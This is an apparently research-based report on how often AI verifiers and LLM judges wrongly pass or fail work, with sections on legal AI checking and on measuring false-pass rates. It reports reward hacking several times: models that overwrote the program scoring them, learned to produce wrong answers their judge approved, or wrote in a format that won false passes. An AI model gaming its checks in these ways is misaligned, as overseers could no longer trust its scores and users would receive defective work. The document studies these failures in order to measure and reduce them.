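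They also used the exact checker for some of the training steps. When they used it once every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the rewarded feature alongside correct reasoning.

The flaws in this study were artificial and the task was simple, but models have found similar flaws in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with an LLM judge in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit answers with no content. In another study, the model could overwrite the program that scored it. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and by the end it solved only 1.2% of the coding problems.

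### Approval without accuracy

A model can also learn to write wrong answers that look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school-level word problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low.

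After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one run that Zhou reports in detail, the false-pass rate rose from 65% to 91% and *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.06, which means the judge could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

When Zhou used the hidden answers as the reward instead, the judge's pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This suggests that the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method.

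After training, judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers, so the model wasn't just exploiting a quirk of its own judge. A panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Training the model against the whole panel raised the panel's acceptance rate to about 73%.

The effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If its accuracy is *a*, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy is

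(1 − *a*)*f* − *ag*,

which can never exceed 1 − *a*. A model that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 84% of the time leaves room for only 16. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 8.6 points. The outcome also varied by chance. With a Gemma model as both author and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

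The problem largely went away when the judge had to work out its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On a sample of 128 questions, the false-pass rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the model's if unsure. Zhou found no false passes among about 380 wrong answers when the model trained on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer.

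Having the judge solve each problem first worked because it could solve 93% of them. It can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. The same method did not help the medical-image judges, which usually repeated the error.

### A model that learned its judge's favourite format

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a similar failure by accident while training four models, each with four mixtures of rewards, to learn when to decline a question. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with an answer key. After about 400 uneventful steps, the share of answers judged correct on a separate set of questions, SimpleQA, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

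At the end of training, Su checked 150 of these questions more closely. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the correct answer from the key, so most of the passes were false. Five runs of the same judge gave almost the same result. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve.

The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of made-up background. To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite other models' answers in a more structured style without changing their content. The share judged correct on SimpleQA rose by 11 to 12 points. This supports the idea that the format was responsible, but the rewriting model may also have corrected some answers, and the gains were larger when a stronger model did the rewriting.

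This judge had the answer key and still gave false passes that a model could trigger, so the problem isn't limited to judges without one. Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and did not see the problem again in many further runs. But it had appeared in only one of 16 runs, and Su never repeated that run with only the judge changed, so the new prompt may not fully explain why the problem stopped.

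### What false fails cost

False fails also waste training, especially on hard problems, because they tend to remove useful updates. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and the verifier rejects that answer, all eight attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the verifier instead passes one of the wrong answers, the model learns from a bad example, which can make it worse.

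Mathematics training loses many useful updates this way. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 answers that a matching rule had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. A system called TinyV uses a small language model to recheck the answers the rule rejects. Training with the corrected verdicts raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% and made each training step about 6% slower. The recheck could introduce false passes, but TinyV's false-pass rate is unreported, according to the survey.

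That gain is worth having because it takes little to get, but it is small given how many rejections were wrong. One reason may be that models can learn to avoid false fails that follow a fixed pattern. When the checker in the arithmetic study rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. If the verifier rejects every right answer in a subject, a model can't adapt this way and learns nothing in that subject.

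Replacing a strict rule with a more accurate judge can make training worse. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier was far more accurate than a popular matching rule on a fixed set of answers, but training with it added only 0.8 points. In a different comparison, a model trained against a judge fine-tuned for the task began to exploit it, and after about 450 steps the judge's rewards no longer tracked true accuracy. The rule had more false fails, but the model did not exploit it.

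### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers, such as small test suites, are much more reliable when they reject work than when they accept it. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for public programming tests, simple checks on logic puzzles, and a language model that looked for errors in mathematics. Between 96% and 100% of the rejections were right, but 20% to 78% of the answers that passed were wrong.

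Their method, NOPO, never rewards an answer for passing. It only makes rejected answers less likely. This creates a difficulty, because a rejection tells the model what to avoid without showing it what to do instead. NOPO limits the risk in two ways:

- The push against a rejected answer fades once the model is less likely to give that answer than it was before training.
- The method multiplies each push by the share of answers in the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers passed, the push is a quarter of its full strength, and if none passed, there is no update.

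False passes still affect training through that share, but the model no longer copies them directly.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with standard GRPO on five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 52.9% of the problems correctly at least once when trained with NOPO, and 48.9% when trained with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.1% and 48.3%.

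With only one attempt, GRPO was better. The table gives results for the smaller model on the programming problems in CodeContests.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO made the model concentrate on answers it could already find, while NOPO preserved more variety. But these scores assume that someone can pick the right answer out of 16, and NOPO is meant for cases where there is no reliable way to do that. Its advantage is therefore most useful when a less reliable verifier is available during training and a better one, perhaps a person, can check the final answers.

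NOPO also needs enough rejections to learn from. On mathematics, the language model verifier rejected only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, and NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO with the larger model. NOPO would also be a poor match for the rule in the TinyV audit, because more than a third of that rule's rejections were wrong.

### Small models and short tasks

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were in mathematics, and several important results came from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

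The reliance on Qwen may make verifier errors look less harmful than they are. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen may have improved because it had already seen the benchmark. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm or to the strength of the model, and the question remains open. Whatever the cause, good results from such a model on an old benchmark are weak evidence that its verifier was good enough.

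Small models may also be less able to exploit a verifier, because a model can't learn a trick it never produces. One study in the survey found that shortcuts became more common with longer training and more reasoning. Stronger models might therefore find flaws that the models in these experiments missed. But models don't always learn to exploit a verifier when they can. In a study of models that could overwrite their tests, only two of eight learned to do so without having seen examples.

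Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. Agents can often edit files and run programs, which may give them access to the verifier, and a single verdict may reward hundreds of actions. Results from short arithmetic and programming problems may therefore not carry over to agents.

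## What do false passes mean for legal work, and how often do they occur there?

AI systems now draft contracts, deal memos and court briefs, and other models check some of that work. When a check wrongly passes a legal document, people often discover the error only after a client has signed the document or a lawyer has filed it. Suppose a company is buying a smaller one, and a memo on the smaller company's contracts omits a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party end a contract if the company changes owners. If a verifier passes the memo, the buyer may not learn of the clause until after the purchase, when a major customer leaves. A missed deadline can end a valid claim, and a court can fine a lawyer for filing a false citation.

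The available false-pass rates come from tests rather than everyday practice. One set comes from excerpts of court briefs with planted citation errors, and another from comparing cheaper LLM judges with a more expensive one.

### The lawyer's duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. In a ruling quoted in *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors*, a court said that an inquiry is never reasonable if it doesn't include checking the quotations. One of the lawyers in that case wrote that he had truthfully certified that he did not use AI to write the brief, but had failed to verify sources he received from other lawyers. The court replied that this was not what he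 had certified. Its standing order required a lawyer or a supervised paralegal to check every citation, so a pass from a program would not have been enough.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, also covers work that never reaches a court. Under the opinion, how much independent checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a contract-summarising tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract in the full set. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules, but it leaves room for automated checks outside court if someone has measured how often they are wrong. Litigators already do something similar when they sample the documents that their search software discards.

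### AI checks before filing

Courts have been much less willing to accept automated checks of citations. Mixon reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Amir Mostafavi, a lawyer in the California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok before filing. In the filed brief, 21 of the 23 quotations were still fake, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025).

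Mixon, managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal for the Second District, concludes that AI can't verify AI. The case is good evidence that running a brief through three more models doesn't make it safe. But it doesn't give a false-pass rate, because the filed brief contains only the errors that got through, and the models may have caught others. The result would also depend on what Mostafavi asked the models to do and whether they could look up the cited cases.

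The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 and ordered that his client receive a copy of the opinion. It held that relying on nonexistent authorities breaches a lawyer's duties of candour and competence (McGuireWoods, *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion*, 2025). The opposing lawyers had not caught the fake citations either, and the court denied them a fee award.

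The opinion also set the standard that no filing should contain a citation the lawyer has not personally reviewed and verified, according to WSHB's *First Published Opinion on AI Fabricated Citations in Legal Briefs*. Under that standard, even a very accurate AI check can only help the lawyer find errors sooner. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that another court repeated the standard in March 2026 and added that citing even one fake case can justify sanctions. The lawyers in that case had refused to answer the court's order to explain how they checked their citations.

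An error can get through even when a check works, if someone revises the work afterward and nobody checks it again. In a Louisiana case that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) described in May, a lawyer had Claude draft a brief and a human law clerk review it. The clerk found invented quotations. The lawyer told Claude to correct them, Claude invented more, and the lawyer filed the new version without another review. The lawyer has since promised that a person with a law degree will do the final check of every citation and quotation.

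Sometimes the other side finds the error. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over medication coverage, the plaintiff pointed out fabricated quotations and misstated holdings (the legal points that cases decide) in a government lawyer's response, and the court confirmed them. We can't estimate how often checks fail from known cases like these, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a check caught in time.

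### Automatic citation checking

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton measured how well AI systems detect false citations. They counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and defined five kinds of error based on those in real filings.

A US case citation usually gives a case name and a place in a series of printed volumes. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the second series of the *Federal Reporter*. A database can show whether a case begins there and what its name is. The Princeton paper *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) explains that this is enough to catch a citation to a nonexistent case, or one that gives another case's name. Catching the other three kinds of error requires the text of the court's opinion. The citation may point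 to the wrong page, the quotation may differ from the original, or the case may not support the claim.

The researchers built a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were model-written statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. They tested five models as agents on 390 of these texts. Each agent could take up to 30 steps, such as searching the web, looking up a case in the free database CourtListener or searching within an opinion.

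The table gives the share of planted or known errors that the agents missed, which is the false-pass rate for each kind.

| Error | Missed by GPT-5 | Missed by the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 0% | 3–42% |
| The name belongs to a different case | 3% | 6–47% |
| The quotation is not exact | 17% | 33–67% |
| The case does not support the claim | 16% | 44–50% |
| The page number is wrong | 82% | 75–84% |

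The first two rows are encouraging for GPT-5, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only about 31 nonexistent cases. GPT-5 could catch all of them and still have a true miss rate of up to about 9%. Even a more capable model can't check page numbers without access to the official ones, which free databases usually lack.

The fourth row matters most for the law itself. Looking up a nonexistent case easily exposes it, but someone has to read a misused case to find the error. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point from experience at Thomson Reuters, which sells a legal AI system with citation checks. If a brief misstates three cases and the checker has a 16% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, at least one misstatement gets through 41% of the time. The lawyer may then face sanctions even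 though the checker caught most of the errors.

GPT-5 found 63.1% of the errors across all five kinds without the search tools, and 82.8% when it could use them to look up the cases. Liu and colleagues examined the quotation errors and mismatched names that it still missed. A quarter of these misses occurred because the agent used up its 30 steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Another 21% came from faults such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format.

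GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 47.6% of the passages it flagged contained an error, and the proportion would probably be lower on ordinary briefs by careful lawyers, because half of the brief excerpts in this test had planted errors. One cause was gaps in the CourtListener database, which had no record of 129 correct citations in the test. GPT-5 flagged 24% of these as false. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof of a fake. But some of GPT-5's alarms were useful, because they caught more than ten small mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

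The test may be harder than real checking in one way and easier in another. The researchers created false quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, and these changes are harder to spot than wholly invented quotations like those in *Noland*. But the excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Even so, GPT-5 ran out of steps on more than a third of the excerpts. Newer models would probably do better on everything except page numbers.

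### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Citations are only a small part of legal work, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests agents on whole assignments. It has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 criteria written by experts. An agent receives a short instruction, like one from a senior lawyer, and a folder of documents, only some of which are relevant.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one task in detail. A fictional buyer is acquiring Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million, and the agent must write a memo on change-of-control clauses for the deal team and the board. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan.

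These documents contain nine planted legal issues, and the memo is graded on 57 criteria, with four to nine for each issue. The criteria cover the facts, how serious the issue is, how much money is at stake and what the client should do. To meet an easy one, the memo must report that a licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. To meet harder ones, it must give the total financial exposure or reconcile the different definitions of "change of control" in the contracts.

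The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes. That standard is sensible for serious risks, but the rubric also covers severity ratings and formatting. A memo that fails over a severity rating may still be useful to a lawyer.

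Scores have risen quickly. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published in May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of a private set of tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a score of 14.2% for Claude Fable 5. At the end of October, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.1%. The three organisations used different judges and software to run the agents, so part of the rise may come from those differences. Vals AI used 120 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and its top four systems scored within 4 points of one another.

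Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in the same test. If it had missed criteria at random, it would have completed only 10% to 15% of tasks with 50 to 60 criteria each. It completed more because its misses were concentrated in some of the tasks.

These scores depend on the judges and on the software around them. For the October version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy. If each had been in a different task, no agent could have passed more than 103 of the 120 tasks. Vals AI also found that the judges could not see tracked changes in Word files, so they had to grade some criteria about inserted and deleted text without seeing those edits.

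Even with these faults fixed, a memo can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact that no criterion mentions. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* addresses this by scoring a task zero if the response contains any material hallucination, meaning an important invented statement.

### Cheaper judges compared with Opus

Grading this work is expensive because each criterion can require a separate call to a model that must read the whole memo. Trivedy and colleagues, who work at Harvey and the software company LangChain, tested how far they could cut the cost. They had an agent built on the open model Kimi K2.6 attempt 40 public LAB tasks covering mergers, tax, start-ups, and trusts and estates. The tasks had 2,348 criteria in all.

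Claude Opus 4.7 judged every criterion separately, and its verdicts served as the reference labels. Four cheaper models then judged the same work, first one criterion at a time and then in a batch, with the whole rubric in a single call. A false pass in this study is a criterion that a cheaper model passed and Opus failed.

| Judge | False-pass rate, one criterion at a time | False-pass rate, whole rubric at once |
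|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, revised prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |

A judge's price was a poor predictor of its leniency. Haiku passed almost half of what Opus failed, while DeepSeek, which could cost as little as a thousandth as much as Opus, passed about a tenth. Having a model judge the whole rubric at once cut its cost roughly tenfold. It also made DeepSeek more lenient and Haiku less lenient, and every judge agreed with Opus less often.

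Trivedy and colleagues focused mainly on false passes because a lawyer can review a failed criterion. This reasoning holds only if someone has time to review those failures.

DeepSeek's main fault was passing criteria when the memo contained something related but did not satisfy every part. The revised prompt included instructions to break each criterion into a checklist and to be cautious when the information was unclear. The gain was small. If Opus had failed a fifth of the criteria, the drop from 10.7% to 9.5% would amount to about six verdicts. The prompt was also based on DeepSeek's disagreements with Opus in the earlier results, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

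### A model as the reference

None of these rates measures how often a judge passes work that a lawyer would fail, because the reference labels came from Opus. Suppose lawyers would fail 100 criteria, and Opus correctly fails 85 of them. DeepSeek, with a false-pass rate of 10.7% against Opus, fails about 76 of those 85. Its true false-pass rate is then 24% if it passes the other 15, as Opus did, or 9% if it fails all of them. Opus may also have failed some criteria that the memos had met, in which case some of DeepSeek's supposed false passes would be correct.

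GPT-5.5 and Opus gave the same verdict on 95.7% of the criteria, so they differed on about 101 of the 2,348, or 2.5 per task. Under all-pass grading, one such difference can decide whether a task passes. Trivedy and colleagues treat 95.7% as a reasonable upper limit for agreement with Opus. But two models can agree and both be wrong, so even perfect agreement would not show that a judge is accurate.

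Using lawyers as the reference would be better, though lawyers disagree too. Guha objects in *LegalBench2* that LAB and similar benchmarks treat legal work as right or wrong, when much of it is better or worse and experts can reasonably differ. Lawyers may disagree about whether a risk is "high" or "medium", for example, whereas a criterion about whether a memo states a deadline has a clear answer.

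Guha's alternative is to have several lawyers compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* tested this approach and rubric scoring with practising lawyers, who gave 1,539 scores and 1,530 preferences on 30 legal tasks. It found that preferences recovered the intended differences in quality far more reliably than rubric scores did, for both lawyers and LLM judges. This is a good reason to use comparisons when ranking systems. Comparisons are less useful for deciding whether to send a memo, because the better of two memos may still omit a clause that matters.

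### From one criterion to a whole memo

A firm that uses an LLM judge needs to know how often a defective memo passes, and the error rates per criterion allow a rough estimate. Suppose a task has *m* criteria and a memo fails to meet *k* of them. It passes only if the judge wrongly passes all *k* and correctly passes the other *m* − *k*. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

*f*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *g*)<sup>*m* − *k*</sup>.

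For the 57-criterion memo, assume that *g*, the share of met criteria that the judge wrongly fails, is 0.5%. The two values of *f* are the rates for DeepSeek and Haiku when they judged one criterion at a time.

| Criteria the memo does not meet | Chance of passing, *f* = 10.7% | Chance of passing, *f* = 48.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 8% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% |

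All-pass grading is very good at rejecting memos with several separate faults, even when the judge is fairly lenient. The main risk of a false pass comes from memos with a single fault, which become more common as the systems that write them improve.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 memos are perfect and 300 have exactly one unmet criterion. The first judge passes about 75 of the perfect memos and 24 of the 300, so 24% of the memos it passes are defective. The second judge passes 110 of the 300, which raises the defective share to 59%. These figures leave out the other 600 memos. If 200 of those have two unmet criteria, the shares rise to about 26% and 66%.

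The first judge would report that 9.9% of the memos passed, close to the true 10%, because the 24 defective memos it passes nearly offset the 25 perfect memos it fails. That score would be fine for a benchmark, but a client who received a passed memo would have about a one in four chance of getting a defective one.

Raising *g* mainly discards good work. At *g* = 3%, only 18% of perfect memos pass. But the defective share among passes hardly changes, because a memo with one fault has to get through almost as many correct verdicts as a perfect one. For these two groups alone, the odds that a passed memo is defective are

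(memos with one fault / perfect memos) × *f* / (1 − *g*).

This formula does not include the number of criteria. Adding criteria makes the judge reject more sound memos, but it makes a pass more trustworthy only if the new criteria catch faults that the old ones missed.

### What independence assumes

The calculation assumes that a judge's errors on different criteria are independent, and that every unmet criterion is equally likely to be wrongly passed. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. In the merger memo, each issue has at least four criteria. If the memo overlooks an issue with four, all four are unmet, and if the errors were independent, the judge that resembles DeepSeek would pass the memo about once in 10,000 times. But suppose the memo has a paragraph that discusses the right contract but misses the point, and the judge credits that paragraph for all four criteria whenever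 it credits it for one. The memo would then pass about 8% of the time, the same as with a single unmet criterion.

Related errors can also change how many perfect memos pass. A *g* of 3% could mean that the judge always rejects the same one or two of the 57 criteria, so no perfect memo would pass. It could also mean that the judge gets a few memos entirely wrong and the rest right, so nearly 97% of perfect memos would pass. The estimate of 18% lies between these extremes.

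The average *f* may also be too low for the memos that matter most. The Kimi agent's failures in the study probably included plain omissions, which a judge can easily spot. A memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria is more likely to have a subtle fault in the last one, such as a deadline counted from the wrong date. If the judge passes 30% of such faults instead of 10.7%, about 47% of the passed memos in the example are defective, instead of 24%.

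A firm could avoid most of these assumptions by having lawyers recheck whole memos that the judge passed. This would directly measure the share of passed memos that are defective, including the effect of related errors, though a busy lawyer may also miss a subtle fault.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Harvey also uses a judge's verdicts to train models. It built a legal model called Tenet from the open model Kimi K3, using about 1,750 tasks similar to those in LAB. For each task, the model made eight attempts, a judge graded each against the rubric, and the training algorithm compared the eight scores, much as GRPO does.

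The reward has three main parts: the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved, and a bonus for a perfect score. A false pass on one of 57 criteria raises the first part by less than two percentage points. If the memo meets the other 56, the false pass also earns the bonus and may cause an issue to count as solved. A false pass therefore adds the most reward on memos that meet almost all the criteria.

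The bonus does serve a purpose, because a model can meet many criteria and still complete few tasks. In Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, a trained version of the open model GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of the criteria but passed only 12.6% of the tasks. In Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, the reward for a small Qwen model came only from the rubric, so anything the rubric left out did not affect the reward.

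For Tenet, Harvey compared several candidate judges with more expensive ones and chose Kimi 2.6 for its quality and efficiency. The judge and the model in training come from the same family, which could be a weakness if both miss the same errors, as the models in the medical-image study did. When the attempts in a group had nearly equal scores, Harvey had them judged again. This reduces random errors but would not remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

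Tenet passed almost twice as many of the held-out LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a lead of 9 percentage points. Testing on new tasks shows that Tenet did not just memorise the old ones. But it could still have learned a style that judges tend to pass, since that style would work on new tasks too.

Results with other judges are a better test. Tenet also beat Kimi K3's published score on the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, Mercor's benchmark, which uses a Gemini model as its judge. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own software, and the untrained Kimi K3 rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran it there, so some of Tenet's lead over the published score came from the software, not the training. Having lawyers grade memos from both models without knowing which model wrote each one would show more clearly how much the legal work itself had improved.

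## How is a verifier's false-pass rate measured before it is put to use?

To measure *f*, someone has to run the verifier on work whose quality is already known and count how much of the bad work passes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the standard. Decide what counts as a defect, and rewrite any unclear criteria before labelling starts.
2. Collect work like the work the verifier will judge, on the same kinds of task and from the same people or models.
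3. Have people label each item as sound or defective without seeing the verifier's verdict.
4. Run the verifier exactly as it will run in use, with the same prompt and the same evidence.
5. Report *f* and *g* separately, each with an interval and the number of items behind it.

The fourth step matters because error rates depend on the whole setup, not just the model. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six LLM judges on AI agents that look up patient records and order tests and medicines. The judges wrongly failed 39% of sound runs when they saw only the agent's actions and final answer, but 7% when they also saw what the records system had returned.

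The test items should also be new to the verifier's designers. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions by querying a database. On their development benchmark, answers based on an empty query result were right only 6.5% of the time, so an empty result looked like a good reason to reject an answer. On a second benchmark, 73% of such answers were right.

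### How many defective items are needed

Suppose a verifier passes none of *n* defective items. If its true false-pass rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *f* is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

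The limit rises if the verifier passes even one or two of the defective items.

| False passes found | 95% upper limit for *f* | Defective items needed to show *f* is below 1% | Random items needed if a tenth are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

Only defective items count toward the estimate of *f*, so its precision depends on how many are found. If 2% of the work is defective, someone must label about 15,000 random items to find 300 defective ones. Even 300 may be too few to show that a verifier's false-pass rate is low, because a verifier with a true rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of passing none of them.

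Most LLM judges have much higher false-pass rates, which can be roughly estimated with fewer items. If *f* is near 20%, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either way with 100 defective items and about 4 with 400.

These figures assume that the items are independent. Three hundred unmet criteria from 30 memos provide less information than 300 from separate memos, because a judge's errors within a memo may be related. Ghafouri allowed for this by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the data and recalculating the rates each time, a method called the bootstrap.

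The bootstrap fails when a verifier misses no errors in the sample, because every resample also contains no misses. Five of Ghafouri's six judges caught all 12 of the most dangerous errors, so the bootstrap gave each of them an interval of 0% to 0% for the share missed. If the 12 errors were independent, the true share could still be as high as 22%.

### Natural failures and stricter tests

The most realistic defective items come from the people or models being checked, but good systems produce few of them. Venkat and Anjali set a minimum of 100 wrong answers for their second benchmark, but found only 73 among 983 labelled answers.

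Work from a weaker model or on harder tasks provides more failures to test the verifier on, though they may be easier or harder to catch than the usual ones. Collecting failures from the verifier's own rejections or from users' complaints is worse, because work the verifier has rejected contains no false passes, and complaints leave out defects that nobody has noticed.

For software, a larger test suite can find natural failures with little effort, as it did for HumanEval. Defects that both suites miss make *f* look too low. The added tests may also reject correct programs, as they often did in Zhang's audit of MBPP, and this makes *f* look too high.

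### Planted defects

Planting errors in sound work can supply as many defective items as a tester wants. Programmers have long done this to evaluate test suites, under the name mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a program, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests to see whether any of them fail. For example, it might change `>=` to `>` in this function:

```python
def free_shipping(total):
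    return total >= 50
```

Tests with totals of 30 and 80 pass both versions. Only a test with a total of exactly 50 catches the change.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so a verifier should pass them. For example, if totals are always whole numbers, `total > 49` means the same as `total >= 50`. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) puts the share of equivalent mutants at 5–20%, while *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as negligible, partly because no program can identify all of them.

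Even a small share of equivalent mutants can distort *f*, because they all pass. If 200 of 1,000 mutants pass and 100 of those are equivalent, the false-pass rate is 100 out of 900, or 11%, rather than 20%. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* avoids counting equivalent mutants by accepting a surviving mutant as a real fault only if it fails a larger test suite. This also excludes real faults that both suites miss.

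The same idea works for other kinds of verifier. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 603 grading programs written by coding models at Scale AI for office tasks. All 603 gave full marks to the reference answer, but that check can reveal only false fails. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 programs failed the altered document. Since the programs caught none of the 38 errors, the rule of three puts the false-pass rate *f* for this kind of error at about 92% or higher, with 95% confidence.

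Thirteen of those programs detected the wrong number, but it lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) found a similar pattern after planting seven errors, one at a time, in copies of a single project. The errors included a headline that misstated the main finding, but only made-up data lowered the mark substantially. When a verifier gives a score, *f* depends on the pass mark as well as on whether the verifier detects the error.

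Testers should also run the verifier on the sound originals, because a verifier can catch planted defects by failing almost everything. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in sound runs and compared how often each judge failed the faulty copies and the originals. The difference between the two rates is Youden's *J*, or (1 − *f*) − *g*, where *f* is the share of faulty copies passed and *g* is the share of originals failed. Judges that saw only the final answer failed 56% of the sound runs. When an error left the answer unchanged, they were no more likely to fail the faulty copy than the original. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero to the end of a decimal, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to edited text.

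An average over planted errors depends on which kinds the tester planted. This table shows some of Ghafouri's results for the benchmark's grading program and for a majority vote of the six judges.

| Planted error | Number | Passed by the grading program | Passed by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 5% |
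| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 0% | 65% |
| All eight kinds | 416 | 9% | 13% |

The grading program's overall rate of 9% comes entirely from the skipped checks. If half of all real defects were skipped checks, its *f* would be at least 50%. Real runs do contain skipped checks. A stricter program flagged nine of the 587 unaltered runs that had passed, and in all nine the agent had not looked up a laboratory result it needed.

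### Why planted defects can be too easy

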